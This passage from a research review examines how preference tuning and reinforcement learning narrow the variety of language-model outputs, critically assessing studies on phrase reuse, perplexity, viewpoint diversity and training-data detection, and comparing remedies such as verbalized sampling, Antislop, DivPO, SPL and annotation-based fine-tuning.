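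2. Planning is useful only if an agent's actions affect what happens next. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, there is nothing to plan.
3. RLHF starts from a base model whose output is so random that it resembles such an environment. In the enormous space of possible texts, returning to wording that has already earned a high reward is safer than exploring.
4. The model therefore settles on anchor spans, which make its later text predictable and let it plan around them.

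Li and colleagues expect other tuning methods to produce anchor spans too. They argue that to act coherently, a model of fixed size must give up some of its ability to predict arbitrary text.

The first step is reasonable, although the calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. The second applies less well to language models, because adding a token to a text has a completely predictable result and the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. Li and colleagues present the random environment as an analogy, but a model can reduce its own randomness wherever that helps, which makes the difference important.

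The main gap in this explanation is that coherence within one answer doesn't require repetition across many. A coherent answer has to follow predictably from its own beginning, but that beginning can differ from one answer to the next. A model could choose at random among ten outlines, which requires only 3.3 bits of randomness, and then follow the chosen one closely. Each answer would be easy to plan after the opening, yet the phrases specific to any one outline would appear in only about 10% of samples.

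The planning argument needs its third step to explain why the samples share an outline. But the KL-penalised objective already predicts a preference for high-reward wording, whether or not the model plans.

### Do the tests show planning?

Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that tuned models think ahead. One is a test of self-perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and for a text of T tokens it is

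$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Researchers had base and tuned models continue passages from 11 datasets, including Wikipedia, news and chat conversations, and measured each model's perplexity on its own continuations. The tuned models had lower perplexity, which means they gave higher probabilities to the tokens they generated. If every token has a probability of 0.7, the perplexity is 1.43, and at 0.9 it is 1.11.

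This result shows only low entropy. When a model samples from its full distribution, the logarithm of its perplexity on its own text is an estimate of its entropy per token. Li and colleagues sampled with p = 0.9, so the estimate is inexact, but the test still measures entropy. A model that wrote "the" forever with complete certainty would have the lowest possible perplexity, 1, without any plan.

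The other evidence comes from the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. The researchers took hidden states from the 28th of 32 layers in the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. They then trained a linear probe, a predictor that can only add up weighted inputs, to guess the token one, two or three places after the one that the model was about to produce. They trained it on 100,000 tokens from each of the Pile, a general text collection, and Anthropic's set of conversations about helpfulness.

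The probes predicted the tuned model's future tokens more accurately than the base model's. The tuned model may store more information about what it will write, or its text may simply be easier to guess, which is the reason Li and colleagues give. After "trees stop producing", almost any predictor trained on many of the tuned model's answers could supply "chlorophyll, the pigment". Predictions three tokens ahead also cover far too little text to reveal an outline for a whole answer.

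They also tested each model's hidden states on the other model's text. The base model's hidden states predicted the tuned model's text better than the reverse. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the tuned model kept only a subset of the base model's knowledge. However, the two tests used different texts, and the tuned model's text is easier to predict with either model, which may explain the difference.

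A fairer comparison would use the same tuned text for both models. If the tuned model's hidden states predicted later parts of that text much better than the base model's did, the tuned model's states would contain information about upcoming text that a reader lacks. Even then, that information might not affect what the model writes. To show planning, researchers would need to alter a hidden state near the start of an answer and find that a specific anchor span a hundred tokens later changes while the text in between stays the same.

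## What does the loss of variety cost, and what does it buy?

Tuned models give much better single answers than their base models, and some of the variety they lose is mistakes. The loss mainly hurts people who need many different samples from one model, and it may also narrow the range of arguments that readers see on contested questions.

### One answer in place of several

Suppose five base-model samples each name a different cause of the First World War, while every tuned sample names all five. The tuned samples are more alike, but someone who reads only one sample learns more from a tuned one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that combining content in this way and removing unhelpful content largely explain the apparent loss of variety. In the paper's terms, tuning replaces distributional pluralism, where different samples express different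 views, with Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of views.

One study compared the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat on 434 questions about disputed issues and 50 open-ended questions, with five samples per question. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. Similarity is the number of word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that occur in either.

| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Average length | Similarity between samples |
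|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Base | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| Disputed | Tuned | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |
| Open-ended | Base | 3.08 | 149 | 0.11 |
| Open-ended | Tuned | 4.94 | 552 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 also judged how much of each base answer's content appeared in a tuned answer to the same question. The base answers with the most content missing from the tuned answer tended to be the least helpful, so Lake and colleagues found little sign that tuning had removed useful information.

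The length of tuned answers makes this test easy to pass. A tuned answer to a disputed question is about eleven times as long as a base answer, so it has room for most of the base answer's content. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, where five samples are unlikely to include an unusual idea. A harder test would be to collect the useful points from a hundred base samples at temperature 1 and check whether any are missing from a hundred tuned samples.

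In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to make the base model answer like the tuned model by prompting alone. They gave it example answers from the tuned model and a summary of the desired answer. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had a similarity of 0.33 to the tuned answer, about the same as the 0.34 between two tuned answers. The comparison favors the base model, because it compares the best of five attempts with an average pair of tuned answers, and the summary supplies much of the content. The result still suggests that tuning makes one kind of base-model answer common rather than teaching the model a new kind.

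The argument justifies repeating content but not wording, because a model could name all five causes of the war in every answer and still phrase each answer differently.

### How much of the lost variety was error?

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss in Olmo 3 came from removing wrong answers. Their comparison of all outputs with correct ones gives the share of the loss that remains among correct outputs:

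$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{tuned}}}$$

where $D_a$ is the semantic diversity of all outputs and $D_c$ that of the correct ones. For the final Instruct model on HumanEval, the figures given earlier make this about 10%. The paper gives these shares:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.4% |
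| GSM8K and two other sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The exact share depends on which tuned model is compared with the base model. On IFEval, for example, the share is about 91% when calculated from the Instruct model's figures.

A high share doesn't mean the loss did harm. Pupils who want one clear solution to a maths problem don't need 16 different ones. On IFEval, an output counts as correct if it meets checkable format requirements, so rambling text from a base model can pass. Some of the variety that tuning removed on IFEval may therefore have been poor writing that met the requirements.

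The low share on HumanEval may also hide some narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs using the parts of their syntax trees. The average distance between the Think model's correct programs was 0.53 on HumanEval, which they contrast with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models. But the 0.89 comes from MBPP, so the two figures don't measure the gap between the models on either benchmark.

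Stories have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1-mini judged them in pairs. It chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, although the tuned stories had lost 63% of their semantic diversity. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

These results don't show that better stories require less variety. The RL-Zero models weren't rewarded for good stories, so there was no reason to expect their stories to improve. The base model's stories probably contained many repetition loops, as their low EAD suggests, and almost any complete story would beat a loop. A judge that sees only two stories at a time also can't detect that a model's other fifteen stories follow the same plot.

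### Repeated sampling gains less

Majority voting draws several answers to a problem and keeps the most common one. It works only if a model's mistakes differ from sample to sample. If a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem and makes a different mistake each time, the right answer almost always wins a vote among 16 samples. If a model instead always solves half of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, it is also right in half of its samples, but voting changes nothing.

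On GSM8K, voting among 16 samples raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4. Much of this difference arises because the Think model had less room to improve. It already solved 93% of the problems in one attempt, so it could gain at most 7 points. The base model started at 56% and reached only about 80% even with 16 samples.

Comparing models with similar accuracy is more informative. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on maths each solved about 49%. Voting added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were twice as diverse. Voting counts only final answers, so varied correct solutions can't improve the result by themselves. They probably occur alongside less consistent mistakes.

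Programmers can run tests on each sampled program and keep one that works. On HumanEval, the Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model in one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but the Instruct model solved more with 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute this reversal to the Think model's repeated solutions. However, the Instruct model's programs had lower semantic diversity (0.093 against 0.117), so that score doesn't predict which model benefits more from extra samples. The gap at 16 attempts is also only about four of the 164 problems.

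Voting can even lower accuracy. It did so for every model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because the misconception often won the vote. The base model had this problem too, so tuning isn't its only cause.

### Prediction of ordinary text gets worse

Another cost is that tuned models predict existing text less well than base models do. In their Llama 2 study, Li and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and chat conversations. The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity, even on conversations similar to those used in preference tuning.

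Li and colleagues tested whether the ability had survived in a form that a little training would restore by training both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The tuned models didn't improve enough to bring their perplexity down to that of the base models. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether the ability is still in the weights, and longer training might recover more of it.

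Higher perplexity could also mean that a tuned model ranks the possible next words correctly but distorts their probabilities. Li and colleagues tested this with a word-guessing game on LAMBADA, a set of stories in which a reader needs the whole passage to guess the last word. They counted the wrong tokens that a model ranked above the right one. Changing the temperature would alter the perplexity but not this count.

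| Llama 2 | Wrong guesses, base | Wrong guesses, tuned | Exact matches, base | Exact matches, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7.62 | 9.99 | 68.41% | 56.70% |
| 70B | 6.18 | 8.64 | 67.60% | 66.47% |

At 70B, the tuned model found the exact word almost as often as the base model, but it made 40% more wrong guesses on average, probably because the right word was much further down its list when it missed.

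Phrase reuse may not cause the worse prediction, even though both result from the same training. A model that gives a stock phrase nearly all the probability leaves little for any other continuation, which would hurt its predictions. But the tuned Llama 2 models were extremely confident mainly on their own text.

### Fewer viewpoints on contested questions?

On PRISM, a set of questions about contested topics, the Olmo 3 Think models' answers were 78% less semantically diverse than the base model's. This could mean that the answers contain fewer opinions overall, or that each answer covers the same range of opinions.

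Lake and colleagues found some evidence that individual answers present more sides of a question after tuning. They had GPT-4 classify answers to their disputed questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the tuned model's presented both. The tuned model's five samples for a question also agreed with one another more often than the base model's did.

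Counting the sides represented in a debate can miss a loss of variety in the arguments, though. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 essays by people from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by models from five companies. Each model wrote as many essays on a question as people had, and the researchers then took one representative main argument per model. Within a debate, 65.3% of the people's main arguments had no close match, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

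The models still produced essays on both sides. In debates with a clear proposition, 56.1% of their essays supported it and 34.5% opposed it, compared with 49.7% and 43.1% of the human essays. But when the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, the representative arguments from all five models were for basic hygiene without a neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same, while others wrote about cultural differences, religious purification and the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs.

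The 3.4% figure probably exaggerates the difference. Taking one representative argument per model discards the rarer arguments in its other essays. If the researchers had divided people into five groups and kept a typical argument from each, those arguments would have matched more often too. The newspaper also invited its writers, and editors usually look for contributors who disagree. Kim and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap when they compared the supporting points of essays with the same main argument. Of the human points, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

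Their comparison includes no base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the gap. They do report that human-preference evaluators favoured common arguments, as well as essays written by models. Tuning could widen the gap if the reward model had the same preferences, because it would train a model to use common arguments more often.

None of the diversity scores can show whose views have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another on balance, but they couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different opinions or was just inconsistent. A model could also score high on every measure without ever stating a minority's position. To find out which views have disappeared, researchers would need to list the positions in advance, ideally with help from people who hold them, and check how often each appears in base and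 tuned answers.

### Claims compared with a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted factual claims instead of opinions. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. Another model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that imply one another. If $p_i$ is the fraction of claims in group i, their score is

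$$D_S=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Like the Vendi score, this is an effective number. A model that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, and it scores lower if it makes a few of them far more often than the rest. To avoid favouring models with more text, the researchers reduced the samples to a common level of completeness before scoring them.

For comparison, they applied the method to as many as 40 Google results per topic. The search results averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621. That difference of 489 makes search 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5 (489 / 2,621). The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, states that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. With Google as the baseline, the correct figure is 15.7% (489 / 3,110). "At least"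 is justified because the researchers' adjustment for sample size understates the diversity of search.

The usual gap is also larger than the comparison with GPT-5 suggests. Wright and colleagues estimate an average score of about 940 for models that answer from memory and about 1,600 for models given web pages to draw on. By these estimates, search is more than three times as diverse as a typical model working from memory. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, so narrow content isn't an inevitable result of further development.

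Like the essay study, this one includes no base models, so it doesn't measure what models lose through tuning. It also doesn't check whether the claims are true, so a model could raise its score by making mistakes. The search score describes what people could learn from up to 40 pages, but most people read only a few.

### Repetition as evidence of training data

Similar samples can help outsiders identify which problems a developer used in reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yue and colleagues studied this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind used for Olmo 3, in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026). They are not the Zhang teams behind NoveltyBench and verbalized sampling.

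Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on maths problems with reinforcement learning and counted the 3-grams that appeared in at least half of a problem's samples. Between steps 50 and 200, the number of these 3-grams that expressed mathematical reasoning rose from 856 to 4,673 on training problems and from 840 to 3,476 on new ones. So reinforcement learning can increase the reuse of short phrases even without human preference data, although longer solutions would also raise the count.

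The larger increase on training problems is the basis of their detection method. For each problem, they draw 32 samples and find the edit distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour, the sample most like it. They then average the ten smallest of these distances:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}d_{(t)}(x)$$

A low score suggests that the model saw the problem in training. The method uses nearest neighbours because a model often repeats several standard solutions rather than one. Suppose the 32 samples fall into four groups of eight, with a distance of 0.1 within groups and 0.7 between them. The average over all pairs is 0.56, which looks varied, but the score is 0.1 because each sample's nearest neighbour is in its own group.

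Across eight models, a randomly chosen training problem scored lower than a randomly chosen new problem about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 57% to 80%. Rewording the training problems barely changed it in the one model Zhang and colleagues tested this way.

For the four publicly released models, the new problems came largely from competitions and difficult benchmarks. They may have been harder than the training problems, and harder problems could produce more varied solutions. The researchers trained the other four models on puzzles with a known split between training and new problems, and the average for those models was still 68%. The method is too unreliable to prove that a model trained on a particular question, but an auditor could use it on a whole benchmark to test whether a high score might come from practice on the same questions.

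### The aims of tuning and particular uses

According to Lake and colleagues, alignment tuning commonly aims for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, and developers rarely make variety an explicit goal. Several drawbacks of losing variety therefore fall outside those aims and matter only for particular uses.

Smaller gains from repeated sampling matter to people who can check or compare many attempts, such as programmers with a set of tests. They also matter to developers, because reinforcement learning gets no training signal from a group of samples that all earn the same reward. Worse text prediction matters to researchers who use a model to simulate documents or estimate how likely a text is. They could use the base model instead, but Zhang and colleagues note that many recent reasoning models come without one.

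Consistent mistakes conflict with the aim of accuracy. A person who repeats a question to check the answer may get the same misconception again and take the agreement as confirmation. A model is also less helpful when it repeats itself to a user who wants variety, for example by suggesting the same shop name after the user has rejected it and asked for another.

Contested questions are harder to classify. A tuned answer that sets out both sides may help its reader more than a one-sided one, even if a million other readers get the same arguments. The public would then see fewer ideas, and rating answers individually would not measure that loss. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* therefore proposes a separate standard, the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model makes available. By that standard, repeated wording does harm only if the model also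 stops offering other valid explanations.

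## Can tuning or sampling keep more variety?

Several methods recover part of the variety that tuned models lose, some with little loss of quality. The studies below report more variety in the meaning of answers, in single words or in short phrases. None of them repeated the long n-gram count from the Llama 2 experiment, so we don't know which method would most reduce the reuse of whole sentences.

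### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This works poorly on tuned models because a high temperature raises the probability of nonsense faster than that of good alternatives. For example, halfway through a stock phrase, a model might give the phrase's next word a probability of 0.99, one sensible alternative 0.0097, and each of 30,000 unsuitable tokens 10⁻⁸.

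| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Next word of the phrase | 99% | 91.3% |
| Sensible alternative | 0.97% | 3.4% |
| Any unsuitable token | 0.03% | 5.3% |

The alternative becomes about 3.5 times as likely, and an unsuitable token becomes about 180 times as likely. Over ten such steps, the share of samples that complete the phrase falls from 90% to 40%, but 42% of samples now contain at least one unsuitable token.

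A top-p cutoff of 0.9 removes the unsuitable tokens, but here it also removes the alternative. Min-p sampling, which drops tokens below a set fraction of the top token's probability, does the same if the fraction is a tenth. Removing the cutoff doesn't help much either. The tuned 70B Llama 2 model reached only 53% unique 4-grams without one.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tuned Mistral-7B with DPO and tested it at higher temperatures. Diversity scores usually rose, but quality fell quickly. At a temperature of 1.4, for example, a two-sentence story about a doctor ended in invented words and fragments of code. The temperature could go up to 1.7 with top-p sampling and 4 with min-p before nearly all responses became nonsense. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found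 that quality dropped sharply after raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to get more varied descriptions of fictional people.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, not the model or the sampling settings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several responses with a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee. They argue that a tuned model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, while the most typical answer to their request is a list, which can reflect how common different jokes were in the pretraining data. One variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

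Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, semantic diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. The method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. They report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Quality drops if the list of answers is too long, so they request a few at a time and repeat the request.

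The answers in one list share a context, so they are not independent samples. If a model gives the same five unrelated jokes every time, twenty requests produce 100 jokes with an average distance of about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a model that always told one joke would score 0. Yet two people who send the same request get identical lists. To measure phrase reuse fairly, a researcher could pick one joke at random from each reply, which makes the picks independent. Each joke would then make up about 20% of the picks. That is an improvement on the 100% from a model that always tells one joke, but a much smaller improvement than any single list suggests.

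Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, coverage was 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt and 92.8% with the plain request. Much of that gap seems to come from where the instruction is placed. GPT-4o's coverage was 76.3% when the plain request was apparently moved to the system prompt, where verbalized sampling puts its instruction. Asking for probabilities there added about one point for GPT-4o and six for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

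Other prompting methods add randomness from outside the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* lists one, String Seed of Thought, which puts a random string in the prompt. If each request has its own string, the answers can be generated in separate contexts.

### Banning overused phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had models respond to 2,000 creative writing prompts from Reddit. They removed common function words, then divided the frequency of each remaining word or short phrase by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B used "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often as people do, and the name Elara about 85,500 times as often.

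Their sampler scans the text after each token for phrases on a banned list. If it finds one, it returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.0099. In an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" can survive even that reduction, because every alternative is still much less likely.

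The sampler removed every banned pattern from Gemma's output, and a GPT-5 judge rated the writing slightly higher than before. However, it reduced the speed of generation by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues therefore also developed a training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO). It uses the places where the sampler had to go back. At each one, it trains the model to prefer several alternative tokens to the one that began the banned phrase, while a penalty holds the scores of other tokens close to their original values. They compared it with DPO on the same examples:

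| Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Banning a phrase can shift the repetition to another phrase. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara in 80% of stories, Lyra in 12%, and something else in 8%. If a program bans Elara and redraws whenever that name appears, Lyra's share rises to 60%. The suppression score would be 100% even though one name still dominates, because the score counts only banned patterns.

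There is some evidence that banning overused phrases leads a model to overuse others. In a comment in their settings file, Paech and colleagues write that extra rounds catch overused phrases that emerge after the first bans. But for the run with 2,000 patterns, the same file sets the number of new bans in later rounds to zero. Lexical diversity barely changed under FTPO, so the replacements may have been about as repetitive as the originals. However, the FTPO model's remaining overused expressions resembled those of human authors more closely than any other tested model's did. Probably only some of the repetition shifted to other phrases.

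The list also misses much of the reuse that Li and colleagues found in Llama 2. Half of the 2,000 patterns are single words, and the rest are two or three words long. The method selects expressions that a model overuses across many prompts, so it could miss a sentence that appears in every answer to one prompt and nowhere else. Counting all 10-grams shared among answers to the same prompt, before and after the bans, would test for both problems.

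### Changing the preference pairs

In ordinary DPO, developers often pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, also takes into account how common each answer is:

1. Draw a pool of answers to a training prompt.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Put the answers near the top score in one group and those near the bottom in another.
4. Take the rarest answer from the good group as the preferred one, and the most common answer from the poor group as the rejected one.
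5. Train on this pair with the usual DPO loss.

An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, it uses uncommon words, or another language model judges it to be different. A setting called ρ controls how wide the two groups are. When ρ is 0, the pairs are the same as in DPO, and wider groups give more variety.

Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and job. The original model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. To measure variety, the researchers drew 10,000 outputs and divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. This ratio averaged 24% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, using versions of both methods that generate new pairs during training. Reward scores were nearly equal. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference in percentage points between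 DivPO and DPO, and DivPO's ratio was more than six times DPO's. The test was easy, though, because training and testing used the same prompt.

A second test used new prompts, each asking for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's output was 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. In 16 lists per model for the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness" 11 times, and the DivPO model used its most common word 5 times. If no list repeats a word, the most common word appeared in 69% of the DPO lists and 31% of the DivPO lists, though this comparison covers only single words and one title.

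When the original Llama model wrote full paragraphs from these lists, DivPO's advantage over DPO in word variety shrank to 15%. Since the DivPO-trained model wrote none of the paragraphs, this doesn't show how it would phrase a story.

### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues' method, soft preference learning (SPL), gives entropy its own weight, α:

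$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = β, this is the usual RLHF optimum. A larger α makes reward gaps matter less and also flattens the reference distribution.

Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which four answers receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the votes. If the reference model has no preference among them and β is 0.1, an ideal model would give the leading answer these shares:

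| α | Share of the leading answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard RLHF) | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 55% |

Doubling α therefore hardly changes the result in this case, and only α = 1 reproduces the survey. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with intermediate values of α, because quality falls at high values.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers, which keeps them in the same order of likelihood. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time and can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model writes answer A 40% of the time and otherwise starts with B, which it follows with C 70% of the time. BC is then the most likely answer, at 42%. An ordinary temperature of 2 lowers BC to 33% and raises A to 45%, because BC depends on two random choices and A on only one.

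In chat experiments with Mistral-7B, the researchers paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, which covered meaning, disagreement and content. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine comparisons, and it outperformed all the sampling methods in six. The researchers also looked at repeated features, such as the doctor's name in 100 short stories, but they didn't count long phrases.

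In mathematics, the extra variety helped on hard problems, while standard DPO did best on easy and medium ones. With 128 attempts at each hard school problem, SPL solved 10% more problems than DPO, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. One drawback is that α is set during training, so a developer has to train a new model to change it, whereas a user can change the temperature for each request.

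### Rewarding less predictable choices

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai et al., 2025) adds a second reward to RLHF. A small network predicts the language model's next hidden state from the current state and the chosen token. The model gets a bonus that grows with the prediction error, but only if the chosen token wasn't its most likely one. The bonus shrinks for familiar situations as the network learns to predict them. The ordinary reward still discourages choices that are merely strange.

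They compared it with standard RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, with ten samples per post at temperature 1. Their tests include Self-BLEU, which measures shared phrases of up to four words:

| Model | SFT | RLHF | Curiosity-driven RLHF | Share of the increase reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.134 | 0.337 | 0.259 | 38% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.171 | 0.435 | 0.414 | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.165 | 0.400 | 0.311 | 38% |
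| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.175 | 0.316 | 0.246 | 50% |

This is the closest any of these methods came to a test of phrase reuse across independent samples. The method reversed up to half of the increase caused by RLHF, but very little in the largest model. It reversed only 6% to 18% of the increase in embedding similarity, which measures similarity in meaning. Its reward scores were at least as high as those of standard RLHF on all four models, but this is limited evidence of quality because the same reward model had supplied the training signal. GPT-4 also rated the new models' answers higher on a separate chat benchmark.

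### Keeping the variety of the pretraining data

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning instead of preference tuning. They asked models for stories beginning with "Once upon a time", and a language model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name. The score was the average entropy of the labels.

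In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues credit NoveltyBench with first reporting this pattern. Asking for several stories in one context increased variety but did not close the gap. With this method, the Llama models' variety stayed roughly constant across sizes. The researchers suggest that larger models fit the narrow fine-tuning data more closely. In their training runs, variety was lower when models fit the data more closely and when they were fine-tuned on more examples.

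To test the role of the data, they fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model's output was less varied when the set covered fewer topics. This is more direct evidence than the Olmo 3 comparison, in which other features of the training changed along with the breadth of the data.

One proposed remedy separates the choice of content from the writing. In pretraining, short labels for topic, place, people and other features precede each passage. In fine-tuning, labels also precede each answer, but the training updates only how the model writes the answer, not how it generates the labels. In use, the model first generates labels and then an answer that fits them. In theory, its content stays as varied as it was after pretraining.

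| Story diversity | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| With annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

The method recovered about 85% of the lost variety at 2.5B, 56% at 1B and 73% at 0.6B. Average scores on nine knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of standard SFT. Without annotations in pretraining, the 1B model's story diversity was only 7.06, so adding annotations to an existing model can't provide the full benefit.

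The experiments also stopped after SFT. Preference tuning could still narrow the output, either by changing which labels the model generates or by favouring stock phrases within the answers. The story score measures content alone, so two stories set in different cities could score as different even if the rest of their sentences were identical.

Similar ideas have appeared in reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model with tokens that stand for different modes of answering. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a controllable source of variation preserved diversity during training on maths and code.

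### Choosing a method

| Method | Where it applies | Reported gain | Effect on quality | Closest measure of phrase reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Sampling | More variety, partly from errors | Falls quickly | None |
| Verbalized sampling | Prompt | 1.6–2.1 times the semantic diversity | Human scores rose | None |
| Antislop sampler | Sampling | All listed patterns removed | Slightly better, but 69–96% slower | Short phrases across prompts |
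| FTPO | Further training | Mostly 83–92% of listed patterns removed | About the same | Short phrases across prompts |
| DivPO | Preference tuning | 54% different attributes, against 8.5% with DPO | About the same | Repeated names and words |
| SPL | Preference tuning | Better trade-off than temperature | Falls at high settings | Repeated names |
| Curiosity-driven RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 8–50% of the rise in Self-BLEU reversed | Similar reward | Self-BLEU within prompts |
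| Annotations | Pretraining and SFT | 56–85% of lost story variety recovered | Similar test scores | None |

Developers have little reason to add variety when a factual question has one right answer, and SPL's results on easier maths suggest that adding it can do harm. The exception is a hard problem where a program can check many attempts. For such problems, SPL is the best-supported choice in this group because its researchers measured the benefit directly.

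For creative work, someone without access to the weights can ask for several ideas in one request and pick one at random. A developer who can train the model could use DivPO, with a diversity criterion matched to what should vary, such as names or plots. FTPO is suited to cases where the same stock expressions appear in every story. The annotation method is realistic only for a developer who is already planning a new pretraining run.

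On contested questions, a single answer that sets out the main positions is usually more useful than a random choice among one-sided answers. In a simulated survey, however, the answers should vary in the same proportions as those of the people being simulated. SPL can move a model towards the proportions among its raters, who may not resemble the public. Verbalized sampling has a similar limit. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials were close to how often the states appear in a pretraining corpus. How often a political opinion appears in such a corpus could differ widely from the share of people who hold it.
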